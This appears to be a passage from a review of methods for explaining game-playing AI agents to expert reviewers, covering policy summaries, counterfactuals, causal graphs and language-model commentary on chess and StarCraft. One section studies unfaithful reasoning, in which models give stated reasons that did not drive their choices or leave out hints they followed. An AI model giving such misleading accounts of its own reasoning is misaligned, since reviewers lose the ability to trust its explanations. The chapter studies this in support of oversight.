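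The team led by Charles River Analytics tested counterfactual explanations on people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. Its system, CAMEL, learned from several hundred recorded games how facts such as the number of nearby enemies affected the agent's actions. In an example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the AI would have moved to location A3 if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. CAMEL's model was over 99% accurate on games outside its training data.

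Participants defended a base against waves of enemies and could hand some of their marines to the agent. The researchers had designed it to fail in about a third of the waves. One hidden rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing CAMEL's explanations, participants made better choices about when to use the agent and performed better. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would keep fighting. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* reports no significant improvement without explanations.

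This evidence is unusually relevant because the researchers measured reliance as well as understanding. But the test favoured CAMEL, because the planted faults depended on the positions, health and numbers of units, which are the kinds of facts its explanations describe. Faults that arise naturally may not be so simple to describe. Participants also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud, which may account for some of the benefit. The retrospective does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how reliable the improvement is.

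Some participants understood a correct explanation and still rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Others attributed feelings to the agent, such as "It is scared of the big enemies." Clear contrasts between good and bad behaviour helped correct these ideas. Designers also have to choose which counterfactual to show, since many changes could have altered the same decision. CAMEL's developers had no general way to rank counterfactuals by relevance.

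CausalXRL, the 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, estimates its graphs from recorded games, so experts don't have to draw them by hand. Experts choose the quantities, such as the number of each side's workers or barracks, and the program estimates how each affects the others. One graph summarises the agent's play as a whole, and another shows the effects at a particular moment. In one MicroRTS position, the graph linked blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit, which killed a red heavy unit.

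Eight experienced RTS players, averaging more than 1,000 hours of play, tried the system. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly when they had the graph for the moment in question, and four of eight when they instead had SHAP values, a different explanation, and could look back at earlier states. One question was which blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavies. Players could read that answer almost directly from the graph, so the perfect score does not show that they understood the agent better in general.

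They rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Graph of overall play | Graph for one moment |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand the agent | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with it | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| It included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

They also rated the second graph 4.38 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agent's moves, and 4.75 for the explanation's consistency with the agent's strategy. Nobody checked whether these ratings were higher where the graph was accurate. In a separate test on a smaller version of MicroRTS, the causal models predicted the agent's action correctly 86% of the time.

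Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs imitate the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. A reviewer can therefore conclude less from a surprising link than from an odd prediction in a search tree, because the agent used the predictions in its tree. One player was puzzled that blue's heavy and ranged units each seemed to reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that the agent was choosing between them. In the graph of overall play, both links disappear when the certainty threshold is raised from 95% to 99%, so a reviewer could have accepted a sensible story about a weak statistical pattern.

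## Choosing which moments and games to show

The choice of which moments to show can affect how people judge an agent. Even in Tug-of-War an agent makes up to 40 decisions a game, and in StarCraft it makes thousands. The students who tried the search tree studied seven decisions, all from one game that the agent won. They might have formed a different opinion of the same agent if they had studied seven decisions from a game it lost.

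Watching an agent play from the start until time runs out is a poor way to judge it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, showed people short clips of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when one agent was far better than the other. The better agent seems to have taken more risks early, which viewers mistook for bad play.

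### Scoring moments by what is at stake

A policy summary is a small selection of moments meant to show how an agent behaves in general. Amir and Amir's method, also called HIGHLIGHTS, selects moments where the agent's choice matters most by its own estimates. The importance of a state s is the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps a list of five clips. When a new moment scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip on the list, it replaces that clip. Each clip lasts 40 game states and ends shortly after the important moment, so viewers see what led up to it.

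Important moments are often alike, and showing several clips of the same situation wastes the viewer's time. To reduce repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar clip on the list, and replaces that clip if the new moment scores higher.

Here is an invented example from a game like Tug-of-War. The values are the agent's estimated chances of winning, in per cent, and the summary has room for two clips.

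| State, in order of play | Marines | Banelings | Pylon | Importance | A second agent would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiet opening | 50 | 30 | 54 | 24 | Pylon |
| 2. Enemy marines reach the base | 25 | 60 | 5 | 55 | Banelings |
| 3. The same attack, a round later | 24 | 56 | 6 | 50 | Banelings |
| 4. Enemy marines gather in the other lane | 98 | 97 | 99 | 2 | Banelings |

After two states, the list holds the opening and the attack. HIGHLIGHTS then replaces the opening (score 24) with state 3 (score 50), so the viewer sees two clips of the same attack. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares state 3 with state 2, which scores higher, so it keeps the opening. Neither method shows state 4, where the agent buys a pylon because it estimates that it is very unlikely to lose. An expert who saw the marines gathering might strongly disagree with that estimate.

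The formula also works poorly when there are many actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. StarCraft always offers some absurd action, and its value is a poor guide to how hard the real choice is. Huber, Weitz, André and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, met this problem in a version of Pac-Man with nine actions. Their agents almost ignored some actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. The researchers instead measured the gap between the best and second-best actions. But if two good moves are interchangeable, this gap is small even in an emergency.

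### What people learn from the clips

Amir and Amir ran two online experiments, with 40 and 48 people, and hid the game score from them. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

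People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Huber and colleagues tested whether explaining single decisions adds anything to showing clips. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a saliency map over the picture. Of the three Pac-Man agents, one was rewarded for points as usual, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being eaten. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, then chose the better player in each pair of agents.

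| Clips | Score for identifying important objects | Better agent chosen (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps, which made no statistically significant difference to either task. The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in words (a score of 2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088), but most participants never mentioned them when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when in fact it hadn't yet learned what was important.

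Given this result, some of what participants learned in the 4-Towers studies of saliency maps and reward bars may have come from a good choice of decisions, since the researchers chose them by hand. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) pairs HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition instead of saliency maps.

Picking the better of two Pac-Man agents is easier than judging when to rely on one of them, because a viewer can pick from a general impression of skill without identifying any situation in which the better agent fails. The participants were also online recruits who had just learned or reviewed the rules, so these studies don't show what a StarCraft expert would notice in five clips.

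Newer work adapts summaries to other needs. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, choose demonstrations using a statistical model of what the viewer will infer from them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises team play. With its summaries, 20 participants answered questions about coordination better than with a baseline summary, though they rated the new summaries higher only for completeness. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies which demonstrations people need after an agent has changed, a practical problem for anyone who judged an earlier version. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with written summaries, which a later section covers.

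### Clips of disagreement

A reviewer choosing between two agents can learn little from separate highlights if both agents do the same thing in a crisis. The method in Amitai and Amir (2021), *I Don't Think So*, looks for states where the agents would act differently. One agent plays while the program asks the other what it would do. When they disagree, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps, and then the program returns it to the point where they split. The importance of the disagreement depends on where each agent ended up:

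Im = |V(s_1) − V(s_2)|

Here s_1 and s_2 are the last states the two agents reached, and V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, put on the same scale. If one agent passes a car on the left and the other on the right, the score is therefore low if both end up in the same place. The agents then swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations come up.

In the invented example, the two agents disagree only in state 4, so the reviewer would see that state. If both agents had bought the pylon, this method would have missed it too.

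Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others about half that. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings. Those who saw separate highlights often thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. In a second study, 45 people judged the driving styles of simulated cars. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better in one of two comparisons, mostly because the highlights of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

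### Letting the reviewer ask for clips

An expert often has a particular worry, such as early attacks, and wants to see every example of it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets users search recorded play for such clips. The user fills in drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The program translates these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a language with terms such as "eventually" and "until", and searches for clips that match. Someone who knows the domain must first decide which facts the menus offer, such as a car's lane or whether another car is in front.

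In a test with 40 people with no special training, about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions about matching queries to clips or descriptions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

The second test was closer to a reviewer's job. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and then checked their suggestions using either ASQ-IT or a list of 40 highlight clips. An exact answer earned three points.

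| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Highlights (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Exact trigger in the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The highlights group watched more clips and ended with worse answers than it started with. Three members had identified the right trigger but replaced it with a vaguer one. They couldn't look for counterexamples, and the clips tended to show the moments around a crash without the event that caused it. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

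The scoring exaggerates the decline. Before checking, people could list several triggers and earn two points if the right one was among them, but in the final answer they had to choose one. The groups were also very small, and everyone had taken a course in AI. The experiment still gives good reason to use queries when a reviewer has a suspicion to test. Amitai and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't yet know what to suspect start with highlights and then move on to queries.

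### Sorting a thousand games

A reviewer can also sort whole games by how the agent played and then watch a few of each kind. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) did this with a StarCraft II combat task. The agent had to destroy an enemy command centre. It could first capture side objectives for reinforcements, and one of these, the Starport, provided aircraft the enemy could not shoot down.

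The researchers recorded 1,000 games each from a trained agent, an agent with hand-written rules and one that acted at random. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each moment of a game by 51 facts that a player would understand, such as whether the command centre has defenders.
2. Group together games with similar situations and similar patterns of action.
3. Draw a map for each group, coloured to show where both sides' units were early and late in the game.
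4. Search for short rules that fit the agent's games much more often than the random agent's, such as attacking the command centre with aircraft once it has some.

For the hand-written agent, the rules the program found matched the ones the researchers had written. The trained agent was much weaker. It destroyed the command centre in 13% of its games, against 52% for the hand-written agent. Its 900 sorted games show why:

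| Games | What the trained agent usually did |
|---|---|
| 535 | Tried for a side objective, then wandered around the middle of the map and seemed to avoid the enemy |
| 205 | Lost all its units while attacking a side objective |
| 158 | Captured the Starport and attacked the command centre with aircraft |
| 2 | Too few games to describe |

In the third group, the agent destroyed the command centre 70% of the time. An expert could reasonably conclude that the agent is worth using once it has aircraft. But handing over every game with a Starport on the map would be a mistake, because the agent captured the Starport in only a minority of them. The program can also only find habits that the 51 facts chosen in the first step describe. Sequeira and colleagues didn't test the maps or rules on users.

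### From a lost game to one decision

*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding the decisions worth studying in a single Tug-of-War game. In earlier studies, the same group had chosen the decisions for participants. The tool starts with a timeline of the bases' health, the troops in each lane and the agent's estimated chance of winning with each possible purchase. The reviewer picks a decision from the timeline, watches the replay around it, compares the agent's forecast with what happened, and then opens the search tree. The tree is mostly collapsed at first, with one line of text for each purchase.

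Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrate the tool with an imaginary StarCraft player, Jane, and a real game that their agent lost. Jane sees the health of the agent's bottom base start to collapse at decision 13 and follows the troop chart back to decision 11, when the enemy bought nine marines in the bottom lane. The agent had predicted one immortal. At decision 12, the agent bought troops for the top lane. The search tree shows that the agent estimated a 98% to 99% chance of winning for most of its options, including many in the bottom lane.

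Jane concludes that the agent underestimated the threat and suggests more training on similar situations. The example shows what a reviewer could do with the tool, but nobody had yet tested whether real players would take the same steps.

### How a selection can mislead

**The agent's values are wrong.** HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own values to pick important moments, and Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent's values may pick the wrong ones. In Jane's game, for example, the gap between the agent's two best options at decision 12 was at most about one percentage point, so the version of the formula used by Huber and colleagues would have ranked that decision near the bottom. The estimates began to swing wildly at decision 13, when the damage had started. A reviewer can catch this by looking for sudden drops in the agent's estimated chance of winning and studying the decisions just before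 them. Large differences between forecast and outcome are another warning sign. Amir and Amir also suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

**Highlights hide routine weakness.** In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the importance formula picked positions right next to food, where the correct move is obvious. Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argue that such clips represent an agent's best performance, and they add other selection criteria to reveal its limitations. The trained StarCraft agent ran out of time in 64% of its games, mostly because it moved aimlessly, which left no dramatic moment to select. The reviewer should be suspicious when the clips look much better than the agent's results. Watching a few random clips and one complete game is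 an easy check, and each clip could be labeled with how often that kind of situation occurs. Such a label would also have helped the Frogger viewers, who judged the best agent by one odd clip.

**The games have only one kind of opponent.** If every opponent in the recordings builds up slowly, no selection method can show how the agent handles an early attack. Such a gap may be why KataGo's users missed its weakness. A reviewer can notice the gap by listing the opponents and their styles, or by searching the recordings for early attacks. If the search finds none, the agent is untested against them, and the developer should run new games before anyone relies on the agent.

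Queries that specify how a clip ends can also hide failures. One ASQ-IT user asked for clips that finished in a particular lane, hoping to see the car fail to get there, and the experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the query. To learn how often an agent survives an early attack, the reviewer should ask for every game that contains one, whatever the result.

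## Explanations written by language models

A reviewer can now ask a language model why a game-playing agent didn't take a pawn and get an answer in plain English. How far the reviewer should trust the answer depends on where the model got its information. The model may be describing another agent's play from recorded data, running analysis tools on that agent, or playing the game itself and giving reasons for its own moves.

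An invented chess position shows how each of these can go wrong:

| | White (the agent, to move) | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | g1 | g8 |
| Rook | a1 | c8 |
| Pawns | f2, g2, h2 | a7, f7, g7, h7 |

White's rook could capture the pawn on a7, but it would then stop guarding the first row. Black's rook would go to c1 and give checkmate, because White's own pawns block the king's escape. The agent instead pushes its h-pawn one square, a move players write as "h3". This gives the king a way out through h2.

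The reason chess books often give for the move h3 is that it keeps Black's bishop out of g4. A language model might give the same reason in a position where Black has no bishop.

### Describing another agent from its data

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, built a commentator that works from a chess engine's signals. It would handle h3 like this:

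| Step | Result for h3 | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Score the position before and after the move for concepts such as king safety | White's king safety should rise | The scores can be wrong |
| Pick the concepts that changed most | King safety | The list may lack the right concept; it has none for forks or pins |
| Give GPT-4o these concepts, the engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the board | "h3 makes White's king safer" | GPT-4o may add a false detail, such as the bishop |

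The concept scores come from the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. For each concept, the researchers trained a classifier on this activity to distinguish positions that an older engine had scored very high from those it had scored very low. The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average.

Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. Comments by GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the engine's evaluation raised the score to 0.43, and adding the concepts raised it to 0.60, close to the 0.62 for human comments from a chess forum. Errors about illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 20%, but errors about how good the move was stayed at about a third.

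The games came from forum users, so a comment could be right about a position without explaining why the player chose the move. Comments on an agent's moves can have the same problem. If Leela plays h3, a jump in its own king-safety score is a clue to why it chose the move. But if another agent plays h3 and the commentator uses Leela's scores, the comment explains only how Leela evaluates the move.

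A language model can also describe an agent's general habits. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025; also titled *From Actions to Words*) used agents that moved around small grids, opening doors and avoiding obstacles. A program turned 50 games into written descriptions of what the agent saw and did, and GPT-4-turbo summarised them. Six graduate students who research reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students judged 82% of the generated points correct, with partial matches counting as half.

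They rejected, for example, the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". A language model summarizing chess games could make a similar mistake. After 50 games, its summary might correctly state that the agent usually makes an escape square for its king before going after pawns. But if the summary added that the agent does this because it fears checkmate, that would be a guess, since the language model was given only positions and moves.

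### Answering questions with analysis tools

*TalkToAgent* divides the work of answering a question among several language models, including one that picks a tool and one that writes the answer. Asked why the agent didn't take the pawn on a7, a similar system for chess would have to:

1. Choose a tool that plays out the alternative move. A saliency map would answer a different question.
2. Enter the right position and the right move.
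3. Run the tool, which finds that Black's rook gives mate on c1.
4. Write "Taking the pawn would have allowed checkmate."

The language model can pick the wrong tool, enter the wrong move or misread which side gets checkmated. A less obvious error occurs when the tool is Stockfish and the agent is a different program. The answer correctly explains why a capture was bad, but the agent may have rejected it for another reason or never considered it. To explain the agent's choice, the tool has to use the agent's own move evaluations or search tree.

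*TalkToAgent* reports a test with 90 questions about a program that controls water tanks. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time, and the smallest model tested did so 88.7% of the time. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so domain experts might ask questions that fit the tools less well.

The system's developers also had to decide what some everyday words meant. If a user asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the system makes the pump voltages change more gradually. Chess has no comparable quantity to adjust, and two players might mean quite different things by "conservative".

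Chess offers better evidence on whether tools make the written answers more accurate. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) had language models explain moves in 325 cases, with and without Stockfish and tools that report facts about the board. They split each comment into claims and each claim into smaller parts, then had GPT-5.4 check the parts with chess tools.

| Model | Tools | Parts that were wrong | Experts' ideas covered | Spotting bad moves (F1, out of 100) |
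|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2% | 44.0% | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4% | 58.3% | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7% | 30.1% | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.6% | 53.2% | 83.9 |

(F1 is high only if the model criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones.)

With tools, the models could almost always tell good moves from bad ones, mainly because they could repeat Stockfish's verdict. The tools helped less with choosing what to explain. Even with tools, only 59% of GPT-5.4's claims passed in full, since a claim fails if any part of it, or any link between its parts, is wrong. Most of the remaining errors were about tactics, such as missing a defence. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the exact error rates are probably out of date.

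### Players that give their own reasons

A language model that plays chess receives the position as text, usually writes some reasoning and then names a move. It can misread the board, write reasoning that has no effect on the move, or leave out what did affect it. For example, it might play h3 and write that its king needed an escape square. The king did need one, but the model may have chosen h3 only because the move is common.

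Reviewers may not see the original reasoning either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it. Summarizing can also change the reasons given.

Until recently, language models played chess too badly for their explanations to be much use. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to Leela's internal activity and trained it on explanations that it had improved by looking ahead. The resulting model, QUEEN, has an estimated rating of 2697 on the chess site Lichess, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. On 1,000 positions from human games, its first move was sound 97.1% of the time, but the full sequence of moves it predicted was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time.

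QUEEN plays chess much better than GPT-5.6-Sol, but its explanations scored lower for using chess concepts correctly, at 2.76 out of 5 against 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge, and no human readers took part, so the comparison may be unfair to QUEEN. Still, a reviewer can't assume that a strong move comes with a good explanation.

In one example from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN names the best move before giving its reasons, so it could have come up with the reasons after choosing the move. When several moves were about equally good, QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's top move 54% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy Leela's move and add an explanation. But this doesn't show that QUEEN's written reasons determine its move.

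Language models also play StarCraft II. In *JEV-Star* (2026), GPT-6 sets goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking, while a faster model picks the actions. The pair twice beat the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. A reviewer can read GPT-6's plan to see why the army is waiting, but the plan may not explain why the faster model chose a particular action.

The agent in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) predicts in text the result of its intended action, then revises the action. This raised its win rate against three levels of the built-in AI by 30%, 15% and 30%. Reviewers can compare these predictions with what happened next, as they can with predictions in a search tree. Some other systems don't play at normal speed. For example, *Orak* (2025) pauses StarCraft while the language model generates its response.

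Public tournaments now produce a lot of this reasoning. Esports Radar reported that viewers of the first Game Arena chess tournament could see the models' reasoning steps, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that poker and Werewolf were added later. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) records models' reasoning at every move of simpler board games. Anyone who wants to use these records to judge a player first needs to know whether the stated reasons reflect how the model chose its moves.

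### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

One way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it mentions and run the decision again. If the model really played h3 to give its king an escape, its choices should follow this pattern:

| Change to the position | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| White's h-pawn starts on h3 | Take the pawn on a7, because the king can already escape |
| Black's g-pawn starts on g6 | Still make an escape square, because mate on c1 still works |

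If a language model playing White moves a pawn to h3 and writes that its king needs an escape square, an expert can test that explanation by giving it the same position with the pawn already on h3. If the model then makes another quiet pawn move and again writes that its king needs an escape, the original reason was probably a stock phrase. *Position* (2026) describes the same kind of test for written reasoning in general, which involves changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

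A single rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 answers for the original input. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names had evidently misled it. The researchers also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planting misleading hints.

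A reason that passes such a test predicts what the model does, but it may not describe the calculation inside the model. The edit may also change more than intended. With the pawn already on h3, for instance, the model can no longer play h3, so it has to play something else whatever its reason was. A different move is therefore informative only if we look at whether the model now takes on a7.

In one of several tests on chess endgame puzzles, Parfenova (2026, *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*) removed the move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanation and asked Llama-3.3-70B to work out which move it defended. Llama recovered the move 4.7% of the time when given only the board, and 7.3% when also given the explanation without the move. The full explanation raised this to 68.0%, so the explanations mostly identified the move by naming it.

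She also gave a second model plausible explanations taken from other puzzles. With short explanations, the model ranked the correct move in its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. Text can therefore affect the choice of move even when it is unrelated to the position.

When Parfenova shifted a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini changed its move in 96% of the variants. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shifts didn't target the reasons the model had given and could change the right answer. GPT-4.1-mini is also a poor player, solving only about 8% of the puzzles. The same tests on QUEEN would be more useful to a reviewer.

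Evidence from outside games is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models followed a hint without mentioning it, and others in which they kept writing after settling on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. If this holds for chess, reviewers should be more suspicious of a model's reasons for an easy move like h3 than of a long calculation it could not do without writing it down.

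In a comparison cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than others, but the comparison used only one kind of hint. An omission is weaker evidence than a contradiction because a model may leave out an influential cue for lack of room, as work cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests.

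### Helpful or merely persuasive

The main benefit of these systems is that experts can ask about their concerns in their own words. They don't need to know what a Q-value is or build a query from menus. But the studies of *TalkToAgent* and the chess commentary systems measured whether the systems picked the right tool or wrote accurate comments, not whether experts became better at deciding when to rely on an agent.

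Admoni and colleagues compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, using 192 people recruited online. About three quarters preferred the text. Their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between the two forms. For one of the three agents, the text made people significantly more confident without making them significantly more accurate. One participant thought the text had revealed the "code that the agent is using", but the language model had never seen that code.

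Palod and colleagues measured the effect on trust more directly. They showed 125 people AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants knew the subjects but usually couldn't solve the problems.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
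| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues published.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning is persuasive but not informative. The full reasoning did better than this suggests, raising acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Showing an argument for the answer raised acceptance of both. Only showing arguments both for and against the answer noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and with about 25 people per group, even that difference may be partly due to chance.

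Unlike a chess player, who can set up the board and see the mate on c1, these participants could rarely check anything. People who were familiar with a problem seemed to benefit most from the reasoning or its summary, and those who weren't confident seemed to benefit most from hearing both sides. Experts reviewing an agent much stronger than themselves may be more like the less confident group.

### Checks an interface can build in

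Every factual claim should link to something specific the reviewer can inspect, not just to the whole game. "Taking the pawn allows checkmate" could link to a board that shows the capture and the checkmate, and "the agent expected to lose" could link to the agent's own estimate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when they support the claim weakly.

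Software can check many claims before the reviewer sees them. For example, a program that looks up the pieces would reject the claim about the bishop. Asking another language model for an overall mark is much less reliable. Hebbar and colleagues tested an automatic judge that had engine analysis but gave only overall scores. The judge gave high relevance ratings to a third of the 451 comments in which at least half of the checkable parts were wrong.

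The claim-by-claim checker also makes mistakes. Human players usually agreed with it when it rejected a claim (83% to 94% of the time), but much less often when it accepted one (14% to 57%, in a small sample). It missed 21% of the errors that all four players had confidently identified. An interface can therefore use such a checker to remove false claims, but shouldn't mark the remaining claims as correct.

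Some sentences can't be checked this way. *GameCommBench* (2026) separates commentary that describes a move from commentary that analyses it or gives background. An interface could also mark whether each reason comes from the agent's own data, another engine or the language model's interpretation. If the agent's record contains no reason, the interface should not give one.

For agents that write their own reasons, the interface could include a button that lets the reviewer test a reason. For example, the reviewer could move the h-pawn, predict the agent's new choice and see how often the agent makes that choice over 30 runs. The same screen could show the strongest case against the agent's move, with the engine's preferred alternative and its value. For answers that rely on tools, the screen should also show which tool ran and on which move, so that a reviewer who asked about the pawn on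 a7 can check that the system looked at the right pawn.

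## Judging moves that experts consider wrong

When a reviewer objects to an agent's move, the move may be a mistake or a good one that human players have never tried. The reviewer's knowledge of the game makes the review useful, but it comes from games between people. If an agent learned by playing copies of itself, its departures from the usual strategy may be sound, or they may be weaknesses that those copies never exploited.

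Most objections to a strong agent's moves will probably be wrong, even if they come from a good reviewer. In an invented example, 2% of an agent's moves are mistakes, and the reviewer objects to 80% of the mistakes and 5% of the sound moves. In 1,000 moves, the reviewer objects to 16 mistakes and 49 sound moves, so only a quarter of the objections are right. They are still worth investigating, because a move the reviewer objects to is 12 times as likely to be a mistake as an average move. If 30% of the agent's moves are mistakes in an unfamiliar kind of position, and the reviewer objects at the same rates, the objections cover 240 mistakes and 35 sound moves per 1,000, so 87% of them are right. How much an objection should count therefore depends on how well the agent handles that kind of position, which its overall strength does not show.

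### AlphaStar against the professionals

In January 2019, DeepMind released games in which AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Both sides played Protoss in every game, which was MaNa's speciality but not TLO's usual race. MaNa then won an exhibition match against a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do, whereas the agents that won the ten games could observe every visible unit at once.

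Penney and colleagues studied how experts made sense of these games, using the live commentary by Artosis and Rotterdam and videos in which Artosis and MaNa later reviewed the games. Because they could not interview anyone, their evidence is limited to what the two commentators and MaNa, who had just lost, chose to say in public.

The first surprise was that AlphaStar mostly left the entrance to its base open. Protoss players usually wall off the entrance with buildings so that fast enemy units called adepts can't run in and kill workers. The live commentators called a wall "optimal" unless a player is certain of having an answer to the first two adepts, and noted that AlphaStar's opponent, TLO, was building two at that moment.

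A reviewer could use their exception to test the rule by checking how often adepts got in and what damage they did. Penney and colleagues report no such count, but they point out that a wall is useful only if the opponent makes particular choices. It is therefore still unclear whether AlphaStar was wrong to leave it out.

AlphaStar was also unusually willing to charge up ramps. An army at the bottom of a ramp cannot see what is at the top, and an enemy sentry unit can block the ramp with a force field and cut the army in two. In MaNa's first game, the charge succeeded because he had forgotten an upgrade and had no sentry ready. He said that a human opponent who had scouted his buildings would have stayed away. In the fifth game, a sentry cut off part of AlphaStar's army at one point, but AlphaStar also charged at a point when MaNa had no sentry. After reviewing the games, Artosis concluded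 that ramps and force fields had caused AlphaStar's worst problems and also won it games. He thought people might respect ramps so much because they had been hurt there so often.

A little arithmetic shows why the results of a few charges can't settle the matter. If a charge gains G when there is no sentry and loses L when there is one, it pays on average when the probability of a sentry, p, satisfies

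p < G / (G + L)

If success raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and failure lowers it by 20, charging up the ramp is worthwhile as long as p, the probability that a sentry is at the top, is below 0.6. To judge the decision, a reviewer needs to know how likely a sentry was given what AlphaStar had seen. That probability will rise once opponents notice the habit and keep a sentry at the top of every ramp, so a tactic that wins a five-game match could lose a longer one.

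### Too many workers

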